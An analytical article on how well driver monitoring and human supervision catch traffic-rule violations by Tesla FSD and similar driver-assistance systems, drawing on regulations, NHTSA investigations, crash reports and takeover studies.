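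Each time FSD switches off in this way, the driver gets a "strikeout". Five strikeouts suspend FSD and Autosteer, Tesla's simpler steering feature, for a week, but Tesla removes a strikeout after three and a half days without another. A driver who ignored the warnings to the end once every four days would collect about 90 strikeouts a year and never be suspended. This is probably too lenient, although losing the system for the rest of each trip is also a penalty. Regulation 171 requires a lockout only for the current trip, and only after the car has begun stopping itself more than once. Tesla sensibly does not count the driver's own takeovers as misuse, because penalising them would discourage drivers from correcting the car.

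Ford's BlueCruise also combines a torque sensor with a camera that follows the driver's gaze. Nold (2023), presenting the system for Ford, said the combination was as safe as the hands-on-wheel requirement in Regulation 79. He said that gaze monitoring "forces" drivers to look at the road, though a warning can only prompt them to. Ford also limited the system to divided highways in Great Britain, Germany and Spain, where it had approval at the time, and excluded tunnels, toll areas and tight curves. That left about 94% of the 65,000 km of such roads.

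FSD also works on city streets, where an inattentive driver can miss many more kinds of violation, so it needs stricter monitoring than BlueCruise to achieve the same compliance. In Europe, Regulation 171 limits how long a car can wait before warning the driver, but Mütze notes that the regulation does not apply in the United States or Canada, so carmakers there have more freedom to set the delay.

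### Six seconds on a phone during a lane change

Suppose a driver looks down at a phone for six seconds while the car is travelling at 60 km/h and about to cross a solid line. A wheel reaches the line 1.5 seconds after the car starts moving sideways, and the lane change takes four seconds. The regulation normally requires the car to indicate for at least three seconds before it starts to move over. The outcome depends on whether the driver looks down when the indicator comes on or when the car starts moving sideways.

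| Time after looking down | Driver looks down as the car starts moving over | Driver looks down as the indicator comes on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car starts moving sideways | The car starts indicating |
| 1.5 s | A wheel reaches the solid line | The car is still indicating |
| 3 s | The car is mostly in the next lane | The lane change is due, but the car may not start it if it has detected that the driver is disengaged |
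| 4 s | The lane change is complete | The car stays in its lane |
| 5 s | Latest time for the first eyes-on-road request | Latest time for the first eyes-on-road request |
| 6 s | The driver looks up, 100 m further on | The driver looks up, 100 m further on |

In the first case, the warning can come 3.5 seconds after the violation. Even with Mütze's two-second limit, it would come half a second after the violation. The driver then needs time to work out what has happened. Rezaei and Azarmi put the time needed to switch from another activity back to driving at about 1.6 seconds, in addition to an attentive driver's reaction time.

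The rule that blocks the lane change in the second case is more useful than any warning. It depends on how quickly the system detects that the driver is disengaged, but the original text doesn't specify a time. A May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would set the time at more than two seconds. Under that proposal, the car in the second case would still stay in its lane. But if the driver looked down only one second before the car was due to move, the lane change could begin, and a wheel would reach the line 1.5 seconds later with the driver still looking at the phone. The proposal would also require manufacturers to describe what their systems do if the driver becomes disengaged partway through a manoeuvre.

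At 10 km/h, the regulation would not require an eyes-on-road request, and the car would travel about 17 m in the same six seconds. This is farther than the 13.6 m of lane line visible to the camera in the earlier queue example. Even if all of the visible line looked broken when the driver looked down, the line beside the car could be solid by the time they looked up.

A Tesla might react to the phone sooner than the regulation requires, because its camera also checks whether the driver's hands are occupied. The manual does not specify how soon, and the message would not mention the solid line.

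### Watching the road without reading it

The main limit of driver monitoring is that it estimates where the driver is looking, not whether the driver has read a road marking or understood the car's plan. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) argues that eye tracking cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else. Even a driver who is thinking about the traffic may be watching the wrong part of it.

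More precise eye tracking would help only slightly. For a driver in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, with eyes 1.2 m above the road, the lane line 30 m ahead is about 4° from straight ahead. A measure that accepts any gaze within 8° of the road's centre gives the same result whether the driver is reading the line or staring at the lorry in front. A more precise system could compare the gaze with the position of each marking, but drivers can look directly at a marking without taking it in.

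Drivers also have trouble finding out what the car will do next. The planned path on the screen is one of the few advance clues, but reading it takes their eyes off the road. Regulation 171 doesn't count the dashboard as a relevant area, so a driver studying the display to understand the next lane change looks as inattentive to the monitoring system as one choosing music. Mütze defends this exclusion by arguing that any message that takes more than two seconds to read is badly designed. That is reasonable, but it means the car should show its planned manoeuvre in a form drivers can read at a glance, or announce it by sound. The May 2026 proposal appears to relax the exclusion by allowing the dashboard to count as relevant for up to three seconds.

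Regulators still rely heavily on monitoring. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved a version of FSD that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep their hands available. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW says that "continuous and strict monitoring" makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance. RDW assessed and tested the system for more than 18 months, so its claim is based on more than the design of the warnings. But monitoring can support that claim only to the extent that drivers who look ahead catch the car's errors.

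### Sunglasses, darkness and false alarms

Dark glasses can hide the pupils and eyelids, so the camera can detect little more than which way the head is facing. A sleeping driver whose head stays upright may then look much like an attentive one. Near-infrared cameras help with some dark glasses and also work at night, lighting the face without dazzling the driver. European Commission rules require distraction-warning systems to work effectively by day and by night.

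Sources differ on whether Tesla's camera monitoring works when the driver wears sunglasses. Digital Trends (2026) reports that the owner's manual says monitoring will not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. A recent edition of the manual says the camera does not need a full view of the eyes and stays active when the driver wears sunglasses. The editions may describe different software or markets. According to the version 15 release notes, published by Teslarati, monitoring will be available more often with hats and sunglasses, which implies that it was not always available before.

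Driver monitoring can also be active but inaccurate. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep in a Tesla doing about 100 km/h on the Trans-Canada Highway, with two children in the car. A US congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers and asked the Department of Transportation whether the camera works through sunglasses. If the drivers were asleep, videos like these show that monitoring can fail, but not how often it does, because people don't film the cases in which a warning woke the driver.

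Under Regulation 171, if an obstructed view temporarily prevents the system from determining whether the driver is looking at the road, the system must not take the car out of its lane. This is a good fallback because a car whose driver wears very dark glasses might miss an exit, but it would not cross a solid line to reach it.

False alarms, however, are a reason to warn less readily. In a hypothetical example, a system checks a driver 1,000 times, and the driver is inattentive in 50 of those checks. The system catches 45 of the 50 but also wrongly flags 2% of the 950 attentive moments, so 19 of its 64 warnings, or about 30%, are false. Drivers who get many false warnings may stop taking them seriously or switch the system off. A carmaker can reduce false warnings by having the system wait longer before it warns, but this also delays the correct warnings.

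### Independent tests of the safeguards

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, published its first ratings of partial-automation safeguards in March 2024. It tested 14 systems and rated none good. Lexus's Teammate was acceptable, GM's Super Cruise and one other system were marginal, and the other 11 were poor, including Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta.

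The institute wanted systems to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, give several kinds of alert in quick succession, and slow the car safely if the driver did not respond. It also wanted drivers to start or confirm every lane change, which FSD does not require. These ratings are now largely out of date, because carmakers have since changed their software, and Tesla has changed its monitoring more than once.

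Under Euro NCAP's guidance (2023), the manufacturer supplies a technical dossier on its driver monitoring, and Euro NCAP's laboratories then spot-test the system. The dossier lets Euro NCAP assess more situations than its laboratories could test, but much of the evidence comes from the company under assessment. Spot tests may also miss problems that affect only some faces or lighting conditions, which Mütze describes as a weakness of camera monitoring in general.

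### The 2023 recall and its aftermath

NHTSA opened the largest official investigation of Tesla's safeguards in August 2021, after 11 crashes involving Autopilot in which Teslas hit stopped emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 US vehicles because Autopilot's controls were not sufficient to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily.

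According to Digital Trends, the software update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, added checks and let Tesla suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. These changes encouraged drivers to respond to warnings, but more prominent alerts help only if the system detects that the driver is inattentive. In 2024 the cabin camera became Tesla's main way of detecting inattention.

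NHTSA opened a query in April 2024 into whether the recall had worked. It cited crashes in cars that already had the update and its own tests of updated cars. The crashes alone don't prove that the remedy failed, because even an effective remedy would not prevent every crash. NHTSA would need to know whether the crash rate fell and whether the drivers in the later crashes had received timely warnings. The recall concerned Autopilot, so its result would not settle whether FSD's monitoring is adequate.

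### Looser monitoring and the Fairfield crash

More recently, Tesla has publicly signalled less strict supervision. When asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, Elon Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state, and Tesla tells drivers in its manual not to use handheld devices with FSD. Musk did not specify which traffic conditions he meant. If he meant slow traffic, drivers would be looking at their phones in the queues where they most need to watch the lane markings.

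Version 15 then made monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles. The release notes do not define strictness. If it means how long the driver can look away before a warning, the effects of higher speed and a longer glance multiply. For example, if a faster profile raised the car's speed from 100 to 130 km/h and the permitted glance from three seconds to four, the car would travel 144 m before a warning instead of 83 m. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, such as too many false alarms in those profiles, but it would need to publish its rates of false alarms and missed distraction to support that.

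A driver who crashed into a police car in Fairfield, California, in October 2026 reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. The crash raises the question of how driver monitoring responds to a sleeping driver, but his statement is the main evidence so far, and investigators have not confirmed that the system was active. In June 2024, a driver in Fullerton, California, hit a parked police car while on his phone and said he had engaged "self-drive" mode, but it is similarly uncertain whether the system was active.

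The Fairfield driver's account, even if true, does not prove that the monitoring failed to detect he was asleep. At 105 km/h, a car following the slowest warning sequence Regulation 171 allows would travel about 525 m before it began to stop. A driver who fell asleep ten seconds before the crash could have slept through two warnings from a system working as designed. If he had been asleep for several minutes, the monitoring almost certainly failed. The car's data logs could show which happened if they record when the system last classified him as attentive and which alerts it gave.

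## Whether an attentive driver can stop a violation in time

Even a driver who is watching the road needs time to recognise that the car is about to break a traffic rule and to intervene, and some violations happen too quickly for that.

### The steps of an intervention

To stop a violation, the driver has to:

1. notice a cue, such as the car starting to move sideways;
2. recognise that the car will break a rule if it continues;
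3. decide that the car will not correct itself;
4. turn the wheel or press the brake;
5. wait for the car to respond.

If these steps take t₁ to t₅ seconds, the intervention succeeds only if

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ ≤ T

where T is the time budget. People who drive without automation never have to decide whether their own car will correct itself. Recognising a violation also takes longer for some rules than for others. A red light is in plain view and means much the same everywhere, whereas a solid line may be worn and its legal force varies by place.

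The examples below assume that the first four steps take 1.5 seconds in total, which is fairly quick. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites earlier research in which drivers needed 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over in non-critical situations.

### A car drifting towards a line

If a car's wheel is 0.8 m from a solid line and the car moves toward it at 0.8 m/s, the wheel touches the line after 1 second. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond starts correcting when the wheel is already 0.4 m past the line.

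The driver has to start correcting within 0.8 seconds, rather than a full second, because turning the wheel doesn't stop the sideways movement at once. If the correction slows that movement by 2 m/s², a car moving sideways at 0.8 m/s drifts another 0.8² / (2 × 2) = 0.16 m.

If the car switches on its indicator 3 seconds before it moves, the time budget rises to 4 seconds, and the driver can start correcting as late as 3.8 seconds after the signal. That leaves 2.3 seconds for checking the line. But the car also indicates before legal lane changes, so the extra time helps only if the driver checks the line at every signal.

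Wang and Zhou calculate a similar quantity from real drives, the time to line crossing:

TLC = (w/2 − |d|) / |v|

Here w is the width of the lane, d is the car's distance from the middle of the lane and v is its sideways speed. Usually d is measured from the middle of the car, so the formula gives the time until half the car is over the line. For a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, moving sideways at 0.8 m/s, this time is 2.2 seconds, but the wheel touches the line after 1.1 seconds. A violation warning based on this formula would be about a second late.

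### A car pulling away at a red light

Suppose a car is waiting 3 m behind a stop line and pulls away at 2 m/s² while the light is still red. Without braking, it crosses the line after √(2 × 3 / 2), or 1.7 seconds. If the driver brakes after 1.5 seconds, the car has already moved 2.25 m and reached 11 km/h. Hard braking at 8 m/s² stops it in another 0.56 m, about 20 cm short of the line. If the driver brakes a tenth of a second later, the car stops about 20 cm past the line.

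| Situation | Violation occurs after | Driver must start correcting within | Result with a 1.5-second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting towards a line, no signal | 1.0 s | 0.8 s | Too late |
| Drifting towards a line, signal 3 s earlier | 4.0 s | 3.8 s | In time |
| Pulling away 3 m behind a stop line | 1.7 s | 1.55 s | Barely in time |
| Pulling away 1 m behind a stop line | 1.0 s | 0.9 s | Too late |

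As part of its traffic-violation investigation, NHTSA is considering whether some of FSD's manoeuvres are too sudden for drivers to supervise. Based on these figures, an attentive driver could fail to stop some violations because people can't react quickly enough.

Drivers usually have more time to prevent a collision than to prevent the violation that leads to it, so a late intervention can still prevent a crash. In the first red-light example, a driver who brakes after 2 seconds stops the car 2 m past the line. This is a violation, but the car probably stops before it reaches crossing traffic.

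### Why drivers hesitate

The start of a violation often looks like the system's normal driving. Wang and Zhou describe a car whose factory system barely slowed for most of its approach to a slower vehicle, then braked late. The driver then took over and braked sharply. Two standard models of human driving would have started braking earlier. A driver who has often seen the car brake late and stop safely has good reason to wait before taking over.

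At a red light, a driver who waits to see whether the car will brake may not have enough time left to stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² has to begin 32 m before the stop line. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 33 m, so by the time the driver can see that the car has not begun to brake, it is slightly too late to stop at the line. If the system normally braked at 2 m/s², it would begin 48 m before the line, and the driver would have about 1.1 seconds to notice that it had not. A car that brakes early and gently is therefore easier to supervise, even if a car that brakes late stops just as reliably.

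A driver who expects the car to obey a traffic light is usually right. On Tesla's European test routes, FSD handled about 39 of every 40 traffic-light encounters correctly. A driver who braked whenever the car seemed slightly late to brake would usually be intervening unnecessarily, and might be hit from behind.

Some drivers see what the car is about to do but don't intervene, because they don't know the local rule or because they want to make their exit. Drivers also pay less attention as they get used to a system.

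### Silent failures in a simulator

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested how 48 drivers in Guangzhou, China, responded when an automated car failed without warning. The participants were 23 to 42 years old, had driven at least 5,000 km in the past year, and owned or were familiar with cars that had driver assistance. They sat in a moving simulator and watched recorded drives in which the car failed to respond to six hazards.

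Three of the hazards were in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. The other three, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board, were hidden at first. The hazard, or a clue to it, came into view 8 to 15 seconds ahead. A takeover was counted when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10° or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down.

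Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analyzed (85%), with an average of only about 1.1 seconds left. They could have seen the hazard or clue much earlier, but some of the delay was reasonable because a clue such as an advertising board is not in itself a reason to brake. Drivers were much less likely to take over when the hazard was hidden or when it was dark.

The 85% probably overstates how many crashes the drivers would have avoided. The simulator paused as soon as a driver took over and skipped the rest of the event, so pressing the brake just before impact counted as a success. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 12 m to stop even if the brakes work immediately, and without braking it covers that distance in about 0.9 seconds. An average takeover at that speed would barely have avoided a stationary obstacle, and with a later one the car would have hit it. The participants had also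 practised with a failure and then experienced six more in one session, so they had more reason to be suspicious than an owner whose car seldom makes a mistake.

Wang and colleagues recorded brain and muscle activity to separate thinking from acting. The delay they measured between one brain signal and the first muscle activity averaged 1.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 4.6 seconds. This delay varied too much for the recordings to show how long each step of an intervention took.

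The car broke no traffic rule in any of the six events. In the red-light event, the pedestrian crossed illegally. The closest evidence on lane markings comes from an earlier experiment, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which lane keeping failed without warning. Drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often.

### Responding to a spoken request

In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) studied takeovers requested by the car. They tested 38 drivers, with an average age of about 28, in a simulator at Villanova University in the United States. The car played a recorded request to take control shortly before it reached either a pedestrian who had entered the road or a crashed or stopped vehicle in the left lane. Each driver faced each hazard three times: with nothing else to do, during a conversation, and during a memory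 task with spoken items.

The type of hazard affected how long drivers took to get clear more than a second task did. Drivers with no second task took about 15 seconds from their first input to get clear of the pedestrian, compared with about 8.6 seconds for the stopped vehicle. In the pedestrian events, the conversation changed this time by less than half a second and the memory task by even less, and neither difference was statistically significant.

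These results do not show that distraction is harmless. Timing began only when the driver first touched the controls, so it left out the time needed to notice, recognise and decide. The simulator logged the car's movements and controls only once a second, which is too coarse to measure a 1.5-second response well. Both tasks used speech, so drivers could keep their eyes on the road, unlike someone reading a phone.

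The spoken request also meant that the driver no longer had to decide whether the system would cope. The experiment therefore shows how people handle a hazard after a warning, but it doesn't test whether they would stop an illegal manoeuvre that the system classified as correct.

### Takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models, mostly in North America. The car's factory system was driving in about two-thirds of them, and the rest involved openpilot, driver-assistance software that people can add to many existing cars. Each recording includes ten seconds before and ten seconds after the system switched off.

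The researchers analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. The recordings they excluded included 4,192 of turns, 2,581 of lane changes and 3,090 of stops at signals or signs. These three groups make up 60% of the collection and cover the situations in which drivers would stop a car from running a red light, crossing a solid line or leaving a turn-only lane. Excluding them made sense for a study of car following, since many factory systems can't stop at a red light anyway, but it means the analysis provides little evidence about violations.

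It does provide evidence about the wait for the car to respond. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun before the system switched off, usually by less than a tenth of a second. The danger often kept growing after the switch-off. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at that moment, the lowest time to collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five.

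This partly follows from how braking works. The time to collision is the gap s divided by the closing speed c. If the car slows relative to the vehicle ahead at a rate b, the time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + s × b / c²

The time to collision starts to rise only when the braking deceleration b is greater than c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. For a car closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 30 m ahead, that means braking harder than 3.3 m/s². Until the car brakes that hard, the time to collision keeps falling even though the driver has already intervened. Among takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off, but that figure is not a typical reaction time.

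Wang and Zhou also looked at what prompts drivers to take over. They divided the speed at which the gap ahead was closing by the size of the gap, and compared the result with what a model of human braking predicted for the same situation. A gap of 50 m closing at 5 m/s, for example, gives 0.1 per second. For every 0.01 per second by which the measured value exceeded the model's prediction, the odds that the system would switch off in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. Adding this measure to predictions based on current speed and distance improved them only slightly, but the result fits the idea that people intervene when a car stops driving as a person would.

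If so, drivers may be poor at noticing violations that the software learned from people. When a car smoothly crosses a solid line at a point where many human drivers would cross, the driver has little sign that anything is wrong.

| Study | Setting | Warning from the car | Situations tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Simulator, 48 drivers | None | Hazards only |
| Azimi and colleagues | Simulator, 38 drivers | Spoken request | Hazards only |
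| Wang and Zhou | Real roads, 364 drivers | Not a condition of the study | Car following and lane keeping |

None of the three measured how often drivers stop a car from breaking a traffic rule.

### Displays of the planned path

One possible remedy is to show drivers what the car is about to do. The Guangzhou experiment tested displays on a simulated windscreen with four groups of drivers. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a missing box meant the car had missed something. Another saw a green line marking the car's path for the next three to five seconds. A third saw both, and the fourth had no display.

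The planned path increased drivers' trust, but the differences in takeover success between the four groups were not statistically significant. Trust scores averaged 46 in the study. Compared with no display, the planned path raised them by 15.5 points and the combined display by 20.8. The boxes had no clear effect on trust, but drivers who saw them felt more aware of the situation.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that all three displays increased takeover success indirectly, by improving awareness. Their model barely supports this for the planned-path display. It estimates a gain of 0.33 through awareness, offset by a loss of 0.34 through other routes, although the loss is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The drivers also rated their awareness after each event, so a successful takeover may have led them to rate it higher.

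However, the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. Only 12 drivers used each display, and the researchers calculated that they had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They cite an earlier study in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen did improve responses to silent failures.

A path display might be more useful for lane markings than for hidden pedestrians, because the driver could see the displayed green path cross a solid lane line several seconds before the car did. The Guangzhou study did not test this. The display would also have to be on the windscreen so that drivers could keep watching the road. The rise in trust is also a concern, because if a display makes drivers more confident without helping them catch mistakes, they may wait even longer before stepping in.

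### Earlier warnings

A car can't warn the driver about an error it hasn't detected, but it can announce every manoeuvre before starting it. The indicator in the drifting example does this and adds 3 seconds to the time budget. A short sound would help drivers who are not looking at the dashboard. Azimi and colleagues cite research in which drivers generally responded faster and more reliably to warnings that combined sound, images and vibration than to warnings of one type. That research concerned requests to take over, and none of the three studies above measured the effect of announcing a manoeuvre earlier.

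Announcements also have drawbacks. If nearly all of them precede legal manoeuvres, drivers may stop checking, and in a queue the gap may close while the car waits. Requiring the driver to confirm each lane change removes the time limit, because the car stays in its lane until the driver agrees. But a driver who has confirmed hundreds of legal lane changes may confirm an illegal one out of habit, and confirmation does not prevent the car from drifting over a line.

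### Warnings that come too late

NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility provides evidence from real crashes about systems that fail to warn. Glare, fog and dust can hide the road from Tesla's cameras, and FSD is supposed to detect this and alert the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened engineering analysis EA26002 to assess whether FSD does so early enough for the driver to respond. According to Digital Trends, the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

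NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. From Tesla's answers, the agency learned of more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

An alert just before impact leaves the driver no time to react and brake. At 100 km/h, a driver with a 1.5-second response covers 42 m before braking and 48 m while braking at 8 m/s². To stop for a stationary vehicle, the driver would need the alert at least 3.2 seconds before the car would otherwise hit it.

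Drivers in fog or glare can see that visibility is poor, but they can't tell from this whether the cameras have lost the car ahead. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes under investigation may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to step in. It asked how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and switch off, and requested any research Tesla had on drivers' reaction times. With those figures, NHTSA could check whether an alert gives drivers enough time to step in.

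In the letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and requested the studies behind the change. A silent message is easier to miss, especially for a driver who is watching the road. Tesla may have wanted to reduce needless alarms. Its answers were due on 12 August 2026.

Tesla began developing an update to its detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash in November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

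These cases are good evidence that a warning can fail when it depends on the system detecting its own limits. We can't tell from them how often this happens, partly because Tesla's data has gaps and may be missing other crashes. The cases also involve hazards rather than violations, although glare can obscure a lane line as well as a vehicle.

### Interventions that go wrong

A late correction can be more dangerous than the violation. Suppose a car is halfway across a solid line when the driver notices. Steering back means crossing the line again, into a gap that another car may have closed. Braking without steering could leave the car across two lanes. If the new lane is clear, finishing the lane change may be the safest choice, even though it completes an illegal manoeuvre.

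A driver can also override a system that was not making a mistake. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), states that the driver had engaged FSD but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right. The car went straight on and hit the house at more than 70 mph.

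The driver's intentions are unclear. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that he said he had switched on FSD while changing the music and then "passed out". Nobody pressed the brake in the final minutes before the crash, and a Tesla executive wrote that the accelerator was still down afterwards. If the driver was unconscious, he was not trying to correct the car. If he was awake, he may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake or pressed it on purpose. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

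The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* describes the findings as supporting Tesla's argument that the driver caused the crash. They support it as far as the speed is concerned, but they don't settle whether the car should have accelerated when the driver pressed the pedal. Engadget writes that the acceleration disabled FSD, while NTSB writes that it "overrode" FSD. According to Tesla's manual, pressing the accelerator leaves FSD on but may stop the car from braking for obstacles.

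Level 2 cars give priority to the driver's input because the driver is supposed to correct the software. Software could limit an extreme input, for instance by blocking full acceleration towards a building. But it would have to recognise the building reliably, and blocking an input by mistake could prevent a driver from accelerating out of danger.

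## How supervision changes over months of use

An owner may supervise the same car for months and notice very few errors. Over that time, updates usually improve the software, while the driver gets used to it and tends to check it less.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for submarines by radar missed more of them the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and motivated. Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory in 1948, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. In later experiments it was complete within 20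 to 35 minutes, so an ordinary commute is long enough for the full decline to occur.

Driving is busier than watching a pointer, and the results for complex displays are mixed. When Adams and colleagues gave people up to 36 sources to watch, accuracy was far from perfect but hardly declined over several hours. A decline in accuracy over time may therefore matter more on a quiet motorway than on a city street.

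People detect a smaller share of signals when the signals are rarer, which is known as the *low-prevalence effect*. Colquhoun and Baddeley, and several later teams, found that people trained with frequent signals later detected more than people trained with rare ones, however common the signals were in the test. Tesla's safety drivers in Europe recorded a failure about every 19 minutes, so they got much more practice at detecting failures than an owner on easier roads does.

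Many of these misses come from what people expect. In many experiments, people still distinguished a signal from the background as well as before, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one, perhaps because they had learned that signals were rare.

In a hypothetical example, a driver intervenes only when a violation is more likely than not, and a particular movement towards a lane line is 20 times as likely before an illegal crossing as before a legal one. If the car makes one illegal crossing for every 10 legal ones, the odds after this movement are 20 to 10 that the crossing will be illegal, so the driver intervenes. After an update cuts illegal crossings to one for every 100 legal ones, the odds fall to 20 to 100, and the driver lets the car continue. This is a reasonable response to better software, unless a missed violation would do much more harm than a needless correction.

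*Automation complacency* means checking a machine less because it has been working well. It can build up over weeks, whereas the vigilance decrement develops within a single period of monitoring. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* covers a survey of about 600 regular users of GM, Nissan and Tesla systems. Many treated their vehicles as self-driving, but a survey of regular users can't show whether they had trusted the systems less at first.

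### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people with the tasks they do worst. Designers automate whatever they can, and the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Monitoring an automated system is difficult because attention declines during a long watch (the vigilance decrement), and because operators stop monitoring effectively once the system has worked acceptably for a long time. An alarm can help, but someone must notice if it fails. Taking over is also difficult, because manual skills fade without use and the operator needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture.

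Bainbridge also argued that when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. A driver may therefore miss a lane-marking violation, because a car that smoothly crosses a solid line into a clear gap appears to be driving acceptably.

Bainbridge's paper supports its argument with other people's studies rather than a new experiment, and car drivers differ from the plant operators it discusses. Drivers can see the road directly and can switch the system off and drive whenever they like, but they have less training, no supervisor to call and much less time. Bainbridge thought that failures unfolding within a few seconds required a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

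### How much better software helps

The number of violations that reach the road depends on the software and the driver together:

violations reaching the road = the system's violation rate × the share the driver misses

The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Case | System starts a violation | Driver catches | Violations reaching the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | Once per 100 miles | 90% | 1 per 1,000 miles |
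| Ten times better, driver unchanged | Once per 1,000 miles | 90% | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| Ten times better, driver less attentive | Once per 1,000 miles | 50% | 1 per 2,000 miles |
| Three times better, driver less attentive | Once per 300 miles | 50% | 1 per 600 miles |

When a driver catches 50% of the software's violations instead of 90%, the share missed rises fivefold, from 10% to 50%. If the software also improves to commit a tenth as many violations, the number left uncorrected on the road falls only by half. If it improves to commit a third as many, the number on the road rises. In general, violations on the road increase whenever the missed share grows by a larger factor than the software improves.

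A driver who starts by missing 10% of the car's errors can at worst come to miss all of them, which is ten times the share, so growing inattention can cancel a tenfold reduction in errors but cannot outweigh it. If the driver starts by missing only 1%, that share could grow up to a hundredfold, which would outweigh the same reduction.

In 12,000 miles of driving a year, the original software would start 120 violations, or about one every three days. The tenfold improvement would reduce that to 12, or one a month. If drivers overlook the same kinds of violation each time, the totals also don't show how the mix of uncorrected violations changes. Drivers might still stop the car from running nearly every red light but let it cross most solid lines, and the software may later be trained on the missed violations as examples of acceptable driving.

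The 50% figure is an assumption. The long-term studies below measure distraction, which probably increases the number of violations drivers miss, but they don't measure that number.

### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvo S90 saloons to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each, between 2016 and 2019. Volvo's Pilot Assist steers within a lane and controls speed, but drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts reviewed video of motorway-type driving above 25 mph and noted when drivers handled a phone or the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or did something similar.

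Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table gives the percentage of time the drivers were distracted.

| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6 and 1.0 | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
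| B (10 drivers) | 2.4 and 0.6 | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0 and 7.9 | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

In groups A and B, distraction while using Pilot Assist more than tripled between the first and second halves of the month. Drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time from the start, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually.

The increase in groups A and B was measured over very little driving. Group B's ten members used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in total during the last two weeks, and were distracted for about nine of those minutes. A few long meals eaten while driving could account for much of that distracted time.

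IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the study found drivers in all three groups more distracted with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. This is true of the second half of the month, but not of the whole month. Over the whole month, weighted by hours, group A was distracted for 10.7% of its time with Pilot Assist and 14.3% of its manual driving, and group B for 10.9% and 11.6%. Only group C was more distracted with the system, at 32% compared with 17%.

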